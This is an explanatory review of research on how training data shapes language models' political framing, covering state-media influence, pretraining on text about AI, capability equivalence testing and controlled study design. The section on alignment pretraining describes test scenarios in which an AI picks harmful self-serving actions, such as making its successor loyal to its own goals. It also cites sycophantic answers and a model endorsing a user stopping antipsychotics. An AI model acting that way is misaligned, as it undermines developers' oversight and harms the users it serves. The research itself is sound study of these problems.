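In the experiment, training on scripted news changed the model's answers most in Chinese and less in English. Among other languages, the effect was largest in Japanese, followed by Korean. Both scripts share some characters or tokens with Chinese. If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, they should be more favourable to China's government when the user writes in Chinese.

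Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which prompt had produced it. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 53% of the time, which is close to chance, although on some of these questions their choices clearly favoured one prompt language.

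With a model as the judge, the researchers extended the test to more systems:

| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 84% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% |

Answers to Chinese prompts were often more favourable to Russia and North Korea as well, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain, so a general tendency to write more warmly in Chinese can't explain the results. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, answered 99% of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did.

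The questions were blunt, such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?", so the researchers repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of these mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the results showed the same pattern. About half of the WildChat prompts on Chinese politics asked for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document, while 30% asked for information or an opinion. A slant in default framing could therefore reach users mostly through such writing, which the blunt questions don't test.

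A difference between languages can have causes other than state media. Chinese speakers who never repeat official phrases may still write more favourably about their country, as the researchers acknowledge. Developers may also post-train their models differently in each language. Finally, a model that adapts its answers to a user who says "I am a conservative Republican" may also adapt them to one who writes in Chinese, giving answers that a reader in China would probably like. The test can't distinguish this kind of sycophancy from the direct effect of state text.

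### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media is the cause, the same pattern should appear in other countries with a controlled press. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Each country's media therefore probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. They then asked about 134 questions on each country, in its own language and in English, and compared the difference between the two sets of answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

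In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the most press freedom, they were about as favourable as the English answers, or slightly less so. The trend also appeared with other measures of media freedom. It held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison, with one exception among the four models. It did not generally appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the effect seems specific to questions about a country's own politics.

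The audit used almost 5,000 prompts, but the sample for the relationship with press freedom is 37 countries, only six of which are in the index's worst category. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more varied text online, and any of these differences could contribute to the trend. The researchers describe the result as correlational.

The paper bases its argument on all six studies together. State media text is in an open corpus, commercial models can complete it, training on it changes a model's answers, and commercial models show the language pattern that such training would produce. The paper concedes that each piece of evidence has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but argues that state influence through training data best explains the whole set. This is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the influence, but it leaves open how much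 of the slant in any commercial model comes from state media, because nobody outside the companies can train the same model without that text.

Most of the commercial models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. For a companion website, Waight and colleagues reran the memorisation test, the language comparison and the 37-country audit on the newest models at the time of publication, and they report that the results held.

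### Training from scratch on different text about AI

Feng and colleagues and Waight and colleagues both took models that had already finished pretraining and trained them on additional text, whereas a developer who curates a corpus can change what a model learns from the start. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on altered corpora, but they altered text about AI, not politics. They tested whether a model becomes more likely to misbehave if its corpus contains a lot of text about misbehaving AI systems.

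They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining:

- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary corpus.
- For the filtered model, a list of blocked terms removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This cut 9.3% of the web text.
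- For the negative model, the researchers added synthetic documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions, equal to about 1% of the corpus.
- For the positive model, they added the same amount of text in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the harmful action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and similar sources, and the researchers generated the synthetic documents from these. Claude wrote the other 1,503 from textbook material, and the researchers did not base any synthetic documents on them.

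All four models then went through identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs. The last column of the table gives the results afterwards, without a system prompt:

| Model | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
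| Negative text added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Positive text added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding positive text had by far the largest effect on the base model, and most of that effect remained after post-training. Removing text about AI helped less. If political text worked similarly, adding examples of the framing a developer wants might achieve more than deleting examples of unwanted framing. But the comparison may not hold, because the synthetic documents describe how AI systems act, and the model has to act as an AI system in the test. A newspaper article on immigration doesn't indicate how an assistant should write about the subject.

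### A reversal after post-training

Before post-training, the model with added negative text chose the harmful action 51% of the time, the highest rate of the four models. After post-training, its rate fell to 27%, below the unfiltered model's 35%. Someone who tested only the post-trained models would have concluded that stories about harmful AI make a model safer.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. They also tried adding the synthetic text later, either only in midtraining or only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, and these results help to test the suggestion. Since the positive and negative documents are alike in subject, source and quantity, their effects can be split into a shared part and a part due to slant:

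shared change = average of the two models' rates − unfiltered rate

effect of slant = (negative model's rate − positive model's rate) / 2

| When the text was added | Negative text | Positive text | Shared change | Effect of slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 26.9% | 13.2% | −14.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Midtraining only | 44.6% | 24.2% | −0.5 points | 10.2 points |
| Final stage only | 45.7% | 15.2% | −4.5 points | 15.3 points |

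When the text was present throughout, documents of either kind lowered the rate by about 15 points on average. Positive slant lowered it by a further 7 points, and negative slant raised it by the same amount. So about two-thirds of the positive model's improvement over the unfiltered one might have come from any documents about AI systems in difficult situations, whatever the systems did. When the text came late, the shared change was much smaller and the negative text had the expected effect. The calculation assumes that positive and negative slant have equal and opposite effects, which may be wrong, but it shows why an experiment needs both versions.

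The timing results are consistent with the researchers' suggestion but don't confirm it. Tice and colleagues also have no clear explanation for why the negative model's misalignment rate dropped sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, even though the share of negative documents was the same as before.

### Other differences between the models

The filtered model differs from the unfiltered one in more than its exposure to writing about AI. To keep the corpus the same size, the researchers replaced the deleted documents with repeats of others, so about 46 billion of its 500 billion tokens of web text were duplicates. The filter also removed favourable and neutral writing about AI. Any of these changes, not only the loss of negative stories, could have caused the drop from 45% to 31%.

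A rate of 45% is also close to the 50% that a model would get by guessing. Suppose the unfiltered model had the same tendency as the filtered one but guessed on three-quarters of the questions:

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 31% ≈ 45%

That much guessing seems unlikely, because the two models did about equally well on general capability tests after post-training. But the unfiltered model had the strongest preference for an option's position, and some of the gap may reflect how it handles the format. The base models that received negative text late in training chose the harmful action 67% and 74% of the time, which guessing can't explain.

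The synthetic documents closely resembled the test. Each article question had about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar scenarios, including the reasons for rejecting the other option. The textbook questions are a better check, and the positive text lowered the rate on those too, from 40% to 6%, while the negative text made no difference. But even the textbook questions came from the same model, used the same format, and covered similar risks. Adding fiction with kind and dependable AI characters during midtraining instead worked much less well. The researchers think this may be mainly because the synthetic documents resembled the test more closely.

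A political version of this experiment could have the same flaw. If researchers add thousands of articles that open with the local costs of immigration and then ask the model about immigration, they may measure little more than recall. Questions about housing or crime, in a different format, would better test whether the model's general habit of framing had changed.

Tice and colleagues report error bars of mostly one or two percentage points, which cover variation across eight versions of each prompt (four formats, each with both orders of the options). The error bars don't cover variation between seeds, because the researchers couldn't afford to train any model twice. They cite work that found training to be fairly stable across seeds, but stereotype scores varied noticeably across Yahia and colleagues' ten runs of a small model, especially for narrow categories. The 42-point gap between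 the positive and negative base models is too large to dismiss as seed variation, but the reversal after post-training is only 8 points and could be due to it.

The researchers estimate a cost of $35,000 per model, so running all four again would cost about $140,000. Repeating only the final stage and post-training would cost far less, and in their results positive text added at that point worked almost as well as positive text added throughout.

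## Testing whether general capability stayed the same

Researchers who altered models' training data were mostly looking for changes in behaviour. A developer who wants to change only a model's framing also has to show that its abilities stayed the same. That requires a different kind of statistical test from the one used to detect a change, and usually far more questions.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

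Suppose the original model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the retrained model answers 84. The original gets ten questions right that the retrained model misses, and the retrained model gets four right that the original misses. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −13 to +1 percentage points. The difference isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the model may well have become much worse.

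In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that the two models are equally good and reject this assumption only if the data strongly contradict it, so a team that tests less is more likely to find "no significant difference".

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin that would matter:

1. Before seeing any results, the researchers fix the margin, such as 1 percentage point.
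2. They give both models the same questions and calculate a 90% interval for the difference in scores.
3. They conclude that the models are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin, here between −1 and +1.

Researchers use a 90% confidence interval because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One test rules out a loss larger than the margin, and the other a gain larger than the margin. If the true difference is as large as the margin, they will wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time.

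In a study of framing, gains in capability matter as well as losses, because a model that has become better at reading political questions can seem to have changed its stance. A team worried only about damage could drop the test for gains.

### A worked example

GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level mathematics word problems, has 1,319 test questions. The difference between two models' scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If we call these disagreements, the standard error is approximately

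standard error = √(share of questions with a disagreement / number of questions)

With disagreements on 6% of the questions,

standard error = √(0.06 / 1,319) ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67 points

90% interval = observed difference ± 1.645 × 0.67 ≈ observed difference ± 1.1 points

Even if the two models got the same score, the interval would run from −1.1 to +1.1. At this rate of disagreement, no result on GSM8K could establish equivalence within 1 point.

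To have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the researchers need about

questions = 0.06 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.01)² ≈ 5,100

where 1.645 comes from the 90% interval and 1.282 from the 80% target. If retraining really costs the model half a point, which is still inside the margin, the number rises to about 15,000.

These figures depend on comparing the models question by question. Suppose both models score about 94.6%. An analyst who knows only the two totals has to treat their errors as unrelated, which implies disagreements on 10.2% of the questions (2 × 0.946 × 0.054). Two versions of the same model tend to fail on the same hard questions, so they usually disagree less often than that:

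| Share of questions with a disagreement | 90% interval with 1,319 questions | Questions needed for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2% (only totals known) | ±1.4 points | 8,700 |
| 6% | ±1.1 points | 5,100 |
| 4% | ±0.9 points | 3,400 |
| 2% | ±0.6 points | 1,700 |

Developers could publish which questions each version got right at almost no cost, and outsiders could then do this calculation themselves.

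The interval accounts for random variation in the choice of questions but not in training. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the team trains each version once, including that variation widens the interval in the 6% case from ±1.1 to about ±1.6 points. Adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty from training, so the team would have to train more copies of each version.

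### What the training experiments reported

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* gives GSM8K scores for GPT-4.1 and 20 of its 22 fine-tuned versions. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6%, and 19 of the versions scored within 1 point of it, including those trained on right-leaning (94.1%) and left-leaning (94.5%) academic economics. The remaining version, trained on pseudoscientific answers about food safety, scored 78.4%.

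The paper concludes that, apart from this exception, fine-tuning preserved general capabilities. The scores aren't precise enough to show this to within a point. The paper gives no intervals for them and doesn't say how often the models disagreed. At a disagreement rate of 6%, the interval for the right-leaning model's half-point fall would run from −1.6 to +0.6, which would rule out a loss of 2 points but not one of 1.5. The average change across the 19 models is stronger evidence, at only −0.1 points. But every comparison uses the same baseline score, so an unusually high or low baseline would shift all of them.

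Comparing the slanted models with the balanced economics models helps to isolate the slant's effect on general capability. Across the academic, assistant and business versions, the slanted models scored between 0.7 points below and 0.3 points above their balanced counterparts, so there is no sign that the slant reduced capability by much.

GSM8K can detect severe damage, as it did in the pseudoscience model, but it can miss harmful changes in behavior. Graham and colleagues trained another version on 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim in them, though the copy stressed whatever helped sell the product. This version scored 95.5% on GSM8K, 0.9 points above the original. But on prompts from users with dangerous delusions, it scored 0.59 for pushing back, compared with 0.74 for the original, and it endorsed one user's decision to stop taking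 antipsychotic drugs. It may still have known the medical facts and would perhaps have given them if asked directly, but a mathematics test can't determine that either.

Tice and colleagues used a broader set of seven tests on their post-trained models, which had seen different amounts and kinds of text about AI. The table gives percentages of correct answers on the four tests that changed most in the models with added positive text:

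| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC Easy (school science) | GSM8K | PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 48 |
| Positive text throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Positive text in midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Positive text in final stage only | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

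The paper reports an average fall of at most 4 points, which it calls minimal. That figure comes from rounded averages. The published scores for the seven tests give an average fall of about 4.6 points for the model trained on positive text throughout. This model's scores fell by 11 points on two of the tests. One was PIQA, where each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. The model's lead over guessing on that test shrank from 16 points to 5.

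Each of these tests has well over a thousand questions, so the choice of questions can't explain drops of 11 points. Random variation in training might explain part of the drops, since the team trained each model only once. Tice and colleagues also point out that the creators of their web corpus had tuned it to raise scores on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text could lower the scores.

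The paper's main table of capability results leaves out the model with added negative text. That model would be a useful comparison because it saw the same amount of synthetic text with the opposite slant. If it lost as much capability, the loss would probably come from adding synthetic documents, whatever they described.

Whether the losses are acceptable depends on the margin allowed, which the paper doesn't set in advance. All three models with positive text would fail at least three tests if the margin were 1 point on each test, but they might all pass if it were 5 points on the average.

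Waight and colleagues report no general capability test for the models they trained on Chinese news, either in the paper or in the supplement's section on that experiment. The closest they come is a comparison between countries, in which answers about the other five countries changed much less than answers about China. This is evidence that the training didn't make the model more favorable to every government, but not that the model could still do mathematics. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which makes severe damage less likely. Still, the original model had seen very little Chinese, so its Chinese may have improved while its English got worse. Separate capability tests in each language would show whether that happened.

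### Choosing tests that can detect a loss

GPT-4.1 already answered all but about 71 of the GSM8K questions correctly. On a test this easy, a substantial loss can look small. Suppose 85% of the questions are so easy that every version of the model gets them right, and the original gets 64% of the remaining hard questions. Its total is

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.64 = 94.6%

If retraining lowers its accuracy on the hard questions to 54%, its total becomes

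0.85 + 0.15 × 0.54 = 93.1%

The model has lost 10 points on the questions hard enough to test it, but its overall score has fallen by only 1.5 points. If the two versions disagree on 6% of all questions, that 1.5-point drop is 2.2 standard errors. If all 1,319 questions were hard, the versions would disagree on about 40% of them and the standard error would grow to 1.7 points, but the score would fall by the full 10 points, or nearly six standard errors. The margin should therefore depend on how hard the test is.

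Very hard tests have a similar weakness. All the models in Tice and colleagues' table scored 10% or 11% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, so their scores had little room to fall.

An evaluator also needs tests of different skills. Good mathematics scores are poor evidence that a model still writes clearly or reads a long document correctly, and writing and reading are the skills most likely to affect a measure of framing. A reasonable set would be:

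| Area | What to test | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hard mathematics and coding problems | Software can check the answers |
| Reading | Questions about long, non-political documents | Misreading can look like neutrality |
| Factual recall | Science, geography, sport | New text can displace older knowledge |
| Writing | Explanations and letters on non-political subjects, which judges compare without knowing the model | Poor prose can look like a change of emphasis |
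| Political knowledge | Institutions, policies, each side's positions | Curation may remove it |
| Argument | The best case for each side, on request | It separates what a model can write from what it writes by default |

The first four areas test general capability. Tests of political knowledge and argument have political content, so they don't measure general capability, but without them a developer could mistake a model's ignorance of politics for a change in its framing.

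Requiring a model to pass every test means each test needs more questions. If an unchanged model has an independent 80% chance of passing each of six tests, it will pass all six only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80%, with a 1-point margin and 6% disagreement, takes about 8,400 questions per test instead of 5,100. Averaging the six scores would take fewer questions, but a large loss in one area might not show in the average, as happened with PIQA.

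### Political knowledge and argument

A developer who removes partisan articles also removes the facts in them. When Tice and colleagues removed 9.3% of a model's web text, the model lost only about 1 point on average across seven tests. That is encouraging, but none of the tests focused on AI, the subject of the deleted documents. The paper also cites earlier work in which rigorous filtering left models ignorant of the technical topics it targeted. Filtering out political text could similarly reduce a model's knowledge of politics.

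General benchmarks would probably not reveal a loss of capability limited to political subjects. MMLU covers 57 subjects, only a few of them political. If a model lost 20 points in one subject, the average over all subjects would fall by only about a third of a point.

A test of political knowledge should ask directly for facts that the model might otherwise just choose not to mention. It should also score separately the facts that each side likes to cite. Here is an invented result for a model whose developer removed many right-leaning articles:

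| Facts | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Often cited by the left | 85% | 87% |
| Often cited by the right | 84% | 74% |
| Not associated with either side | 86% | 86% |
| Average | 85% | 82% |

After retraining, the model's average score falls by about 3 points, but the model can no longer recall many of the facts that conservatives cite. The model's score on each set of facts is compared with its score on the same set before retraining, so the two sets don't have to be equally difficult.

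In the argument test, the evaluator asks the model for the strongest case for a proposition and then for the strongest case against it. People who hold each view judge whether the essay argues it as well as they could. As with other paired prompts, the average of the two scores measures ability. Suppose a model's left-leaning essays score 80 before retraining and 79 after, while its right-leaning essays score 76 before and 60 after. The average falls from 78 to 69.5, almost entirely because the right-leaning essays got worse.

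A low score can also reflect a tendency to avoid making the argument, so evaluators should count refusals and disclaimers separately, state the request plainly and allow several attempts. One strong essay among those attempts is good evidence that the model still has the skill. If a retrained model leads with the local downsides of immigration by default but can still write an excellent case for more immigration, the retraining has changed its default framing and left its ability to argue the other side intact.

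### When truthfulness and political lean move together

Training a model to be more accurate might itself change its politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on this question. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training so that the language model learns to write answers that score well.

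The researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia model and four datasets, which made 12 combinations. The datasets were facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out false answers, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. About 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others was political, and the researchers removed the political items they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually larger in larger models.

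The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the left-leaning statements scored higher because they were more accurate. In the regression estimates, they scored 0.23 reward points higher than the right-leaning statements on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, but only 0.07 higher on climate change, where the basic science is much more settled. The right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty, by 0.15, and on taxes, by 0.03.

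Writing style could also contribute to the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations, for example, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements that contain them. To check this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean after training on the machine-written facts, but its results on the other three datasets weren't clearly related to those of the larger models. Style may therefore explain the lean on one dataset, but probably not the whole pattern.

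Fulay and colleagues do not settle what caused the left lean. One possibility is that Pythia picked it up in pretraining, since Ceron and colleagues counted about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its corpus. Training reward models on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled would help test this. If those models also leaned left, the truthfulness data would not be the cause.

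Later papers don't settle the question. Waight and colleagues cite Fulay and colleagues' experiment to support the claim that developers can't easily remove particular training influences without damaging a model's quality, but the experiment didn't test that. A small result from Graham and colleagues is more relevant. They trained GPT-4.1 on scientifically accurate food-safety answers. On their prompts that invited extreme right-wing answers, the trained model scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and the original scored 0.40, a difference well within the margin of error. The training didn't noticeably move the model to the left, but GPT-4.1 already knew a lot about food safety and may have had little to learn.

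Accuracy and bias could also be linked because models learn both from the same word patterns. Yahia and colleagues measured which words occur together unusually often in training text, and compared this with small models' preferences for stereotyped sentences. The two were unrelated before training but correlated from about step 2,000, during the same early period when the models developed general language ability. The study tested stereotypes rather than political positions, and abilities and biases learned at the same time may still be separable. A developer who curates data to weaken one set of associations should still test capability at the same checkpoints as bias, in case the change also weakens other things the model learned from those patterns.

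### Scoring facts and values separately

Greater accuracy can shift a political score even if a model's values stay the same. Suppose a questionnaire has 100 items, 20 of which have a factual answer. The scoring software counts the true answer as left-wing on 15 of these and as right-wing on 5. A model that gets 60% of each group right gives 11 left-wing answers and 9 right-wing ones:

left-wing answers = 15 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 11

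If its accuracy rises to 90%, it gives 14 left-wing answers and 6 right-wing ones:

left-wing answers = 15 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 14

The model's net lean on these items has grown from 2 to 8, although its answers to the other 80 may be the same. The US purchasing rules require models to be both truth-seeking and neutral, but a vendor that looked only at the total could make its model seem more neutral by making it less accurate.

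Evaluators can avoid this by sorting the questions before they test the model:

| Kind of question | Example | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Does US federal law allow noncitizens to vote in presidential elections? | Accuracy, with errors that favour each side counted separately |
| Disputed evidence | How much does immigration lower the wages of workers without a high-school diploma? | Whether the answer gives the range of findings and how certain they are |
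| Values | Should the US admit fewer immigrants? | Stance and framing, with no answer marked as correct |

People can dispute the sorting. If evaluators count a fact as settled only when both parties accept it, either party can remove an inconvenient fact from the test by denying it. If experts decide alone, they may treat their own values as facts. Specialists could judge the evidence while a politically mixed panel decides which questions depend on values. Evaluators should publish the list and check whether their results change when they reclassify the doubtful cases. They will also have to revise the list because, as Fulay and colleagues note, factual issues can become political over time and political ones can stop being controversial.

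Many real questions need to be split into a factual part and a value part. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on what happens to employment and partly on how to weigh people who lose their jobs against people who get a raise. A grader can mark an answer's claims about employment for accuracy, then separately record which group it puts first.

The same two steps work for free text. In the invented answers about immigration, a grader can check the claim about average wages against the research, but can't check the choice of which point to put first. If a retrained model starts putting school costs first and its claims are as accurate as before, the evaluator can record a change in framing with no loss of accuracy.

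## A study design that separates data, prompt and other training effects

Suppose a developer curates a new training corpus, trains a model on it, confirms that its capability stayed within the agreed margin, and finds that its framing has changed. The slant of the new documents is only one possible cause. New documents usually differ from the old ones in other ways, and developers often change prompts and post-training in the same release.

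| Rival explanation | How it could change the framing | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt or chat format | A new instruction, or new markers around the user's message, alters the answers directly | Test every model with the same prompts and format |
| Different post-training | New examples or raters reward another emphasis | Give every base model the same post-training |
| Repeated or fewer tokens | Deleting text shrinks the corpus or forces the developer to repeat what is left | Keep the token count and the amount of repetition equal |
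| Document quality and tone | Better-edited or calmer text teaches another style | Match quality scores and have readers check the tone |
| Topic coverage | More articles about schools make school costs more prominent | Match narrow topics, not broad categories |
| Language | Text from another country brings that country's concerns | Match language and country of publication |
| Date range | Newer articles describe different events and policies | Match the month or year of publication |
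| Seed | Two runs on the same data differ by chance | Train several copies on each corpus |
| Updated grader | A new version of the grading model applies the criteria differently | Grade all the answers together with one version |
| Leaked test questions | The model recalls an answer it saw in training | Search the corpora for the questions and hold some topics back |

A single study can include all of these controls if the researchers build three corpora and treat the resulting models identically.

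### Building the corpora

For example, the developer might replace 200,000 articles on immigration. The untouched corpus still contains them. The curated corpus replaces them with 200,000 articles that open with local costs. The matched control corpus replaces them with 200,000 articles that resemble the curated ones in topic, length, quality and date, but open with growth or with costs in about the same proportions as the removed articles.

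The control articles should have the same mix of openings as the articles they replace, because a balanced set could also change the model's framing. If most of the removed articles opened with growth, balanced replacements would shift the model away from that framing. Balanced economics answers may have had a similar effect on GPT-4.1, whose scores moved towards neutral in every category.

To check the match, the researchers can show readers a sample of articles without telling them which corpus each came from. The readers should notice a difference in slant but none in quality. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used six judges for a blind check of this kind on the political coding of its answers about music. It also had Claude write all versions of an answer in one request, so that they differed only in the intended stance or tone. A developer who uses synthetic articles could do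 the same.

When curation only removes documents, the control should remove the same amount of text at random from the same topics and dates. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested a random control of this kind when they fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. The model scored 69.5 when trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning, the same as when trained on all 62,562, and 69.0 when trained on 15,607 examples chosen at random. Without the random control, the first result could have been credited to careful selection. The researchers had predicted that selection would beat random choice by more than 2 points.

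### Training and testing the models

The study then has five steps:

1. **Register the analysis.** Before testing, the researchers publish the definition of the frame, the prompts, the number of runs and the main comparison.
2. **Pretrain.** They train three copies on each corpus, nine models in all. They use the same three seeds for each corpus and put the replacement articles where the removed ones stood in the training order.
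3. **Post-train.** All nine models get the same examples, preference pairs and settings.
4. **Test.** Every model answers the same questions in the same chat format, with no system prompt and with the one the company ships.
5. **Grade.** The researchers remove the model names, shuffle the answers and give them to one fixed version of the grader. A panel of people rates a sample, also without knowing which corpus each model was trained on.

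The registered plan should state how to handle a run that goes wrong, because a researcher who decides whether to drop it after seeing its political score can influence the result. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined 50 pretraining runs of small models and found two outliers, both with sudden spikes in prediction error.

Registration also makes disappointing results harder to play down. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set a target in advance for how often their model should obey an instruction to think in English. Reinforcement learning raised the rate by 9.1 points, but they reported that this fell short of the target.

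Giving every model the same post-training rules out post-training as the cause of their differences, but the result is then shown only for that post-training. To find out whether it holds more widely, researchers can train models from each corpus on each of two post-training datasets. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this kind of design to study 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds for each combination. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared only the instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the similarity can't be attributed to the pretraining corpus alone. Nine models built from three matched corpora would avoid that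 problem.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The researchers ask each model many neutral questions about immigration and count the answers that lead with economic growth. Each model writes so many answers that chance variation in sampling them is negligible. The averages over three seeds are:

| Corpus | Answers that lead with growth |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 62% |
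| Matched control | 58% |
| Curated | 49% |

The raw shift from the untouched to the curated models is 13 points. But the matched control models moved by 4 points without the slant, so only the remaining 9 points can be credited to the slant of the data. If the scores of runs on the same corpus have a standard deviation of 2 points, then

standard error = √(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.63

95% interval = 9 ± 2.78 × 1.63 ≈ 9 ± 4.5

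or about 4.5 to 13.5 points. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because the researchers have only six runs from which to estimate the standard deviation. The slant almost certainly had an effect, but it could be half as large as the estimate or half as large again.

The 4-point gap between the untouched and control models has an interval of −0.5 to 8.5. It may reflect newer or better-written articles, or it may be chance.

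### How a system prompt can hide the effect

Now suppose the company's system prompt tells the model to open with one sentence covering both benefits and costs. The researchers test the same nine models with and without it:

| Condition | Untouched | Matched control | Curated | Effect of slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 62% | 58% | 49% | 9 points |
| Company's system prompt | 22% | 21% | 20% | 1 point |

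When the prompt is in place, the slant's effect is too small to detect with three seeds, but a business customer who replaced the prompt would see the full 9-point shift.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the company added the prompt in the same release as the curated data, the share would fall from 62% to 20%. The prompt alone lowers the untouched models' share from 62% to 22%, so it accounts for nearly all of the fall.

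A system prompt doesn't always hide what a model learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues also tested their post-trained models with instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. With that prompt, the model pretrained on positive text about AI chose harmful actions 25 points less often than the unfiltered model. Without it, the difference was 22 points. Their prompt was more general than the invented one, which specifies how an answer opens.

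### Why more test questions can't replace more training runs

A score varies because the researchers sampled particular answers and because training gave them one particular model. If training alone produces a standard deviation of 2 points, and about 58% of answers use the frame, the standard error of the average for one corpus is:

| Runs per corpus | Answers per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
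| 1 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1.2 points |

Three runs with 1,000 answers each give a more precise average than one run with 100,000. A study with a single run per corpus also can't estimate the variation between runs, so its reported interval might be narrow and leave out most of the uncertainty.

More answers do help with the first kind of variation, which can be large. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) used the same models and 100 questions to regenerate answers based on politically framed sources. For one model, the gap between its bias scores for right-leaning and centrist sources was −3.7, −1.7 and +5.7 points across three sets of answers. A larger test would make that estimate more stable, but it would still describe only one trained model.

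*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports the variation from both retesting and retraining. When researchers tested the same checkpoint twice, a stereotype score changed by 0.013 points. When they repeated the training with three seeds, the estimated effect ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 points, so its size varied about twofold even though the test was almost perfectly repeatable.

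Variation between seeds can exceed the effect under study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, about two and a half times the standard error from the choice of 1,000 test questions. The gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than any of the differences between datasets that the researchers had spent weeks interpreting.

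Other measures vary much less between runs. In the same three runs, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a gap of 0.38 between two fine-tuning datasets on a measure of bias in a model's internal activations, with standard deviations between seeds of only 0.013 and 0.024. Researchers therefore have to measure how much their own framing score varies instead of borrowing a figure from another test.

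Capability tests appear to be steadier too, but the usual comparison is misleading. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. They concluded that variation between seeds was generally well below the 95% interval from the choice of questions, but they compared one standard deviation with an interval that extends nearly two standard errors each way. When one standard deviation is compared with one standard error, the seed variation is larger on five of their 14 tests, each with more than 3,500 questions. On Big Bench Hard, which has 6,511 questions, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.87 points and the standard error from the questions was 0.55.

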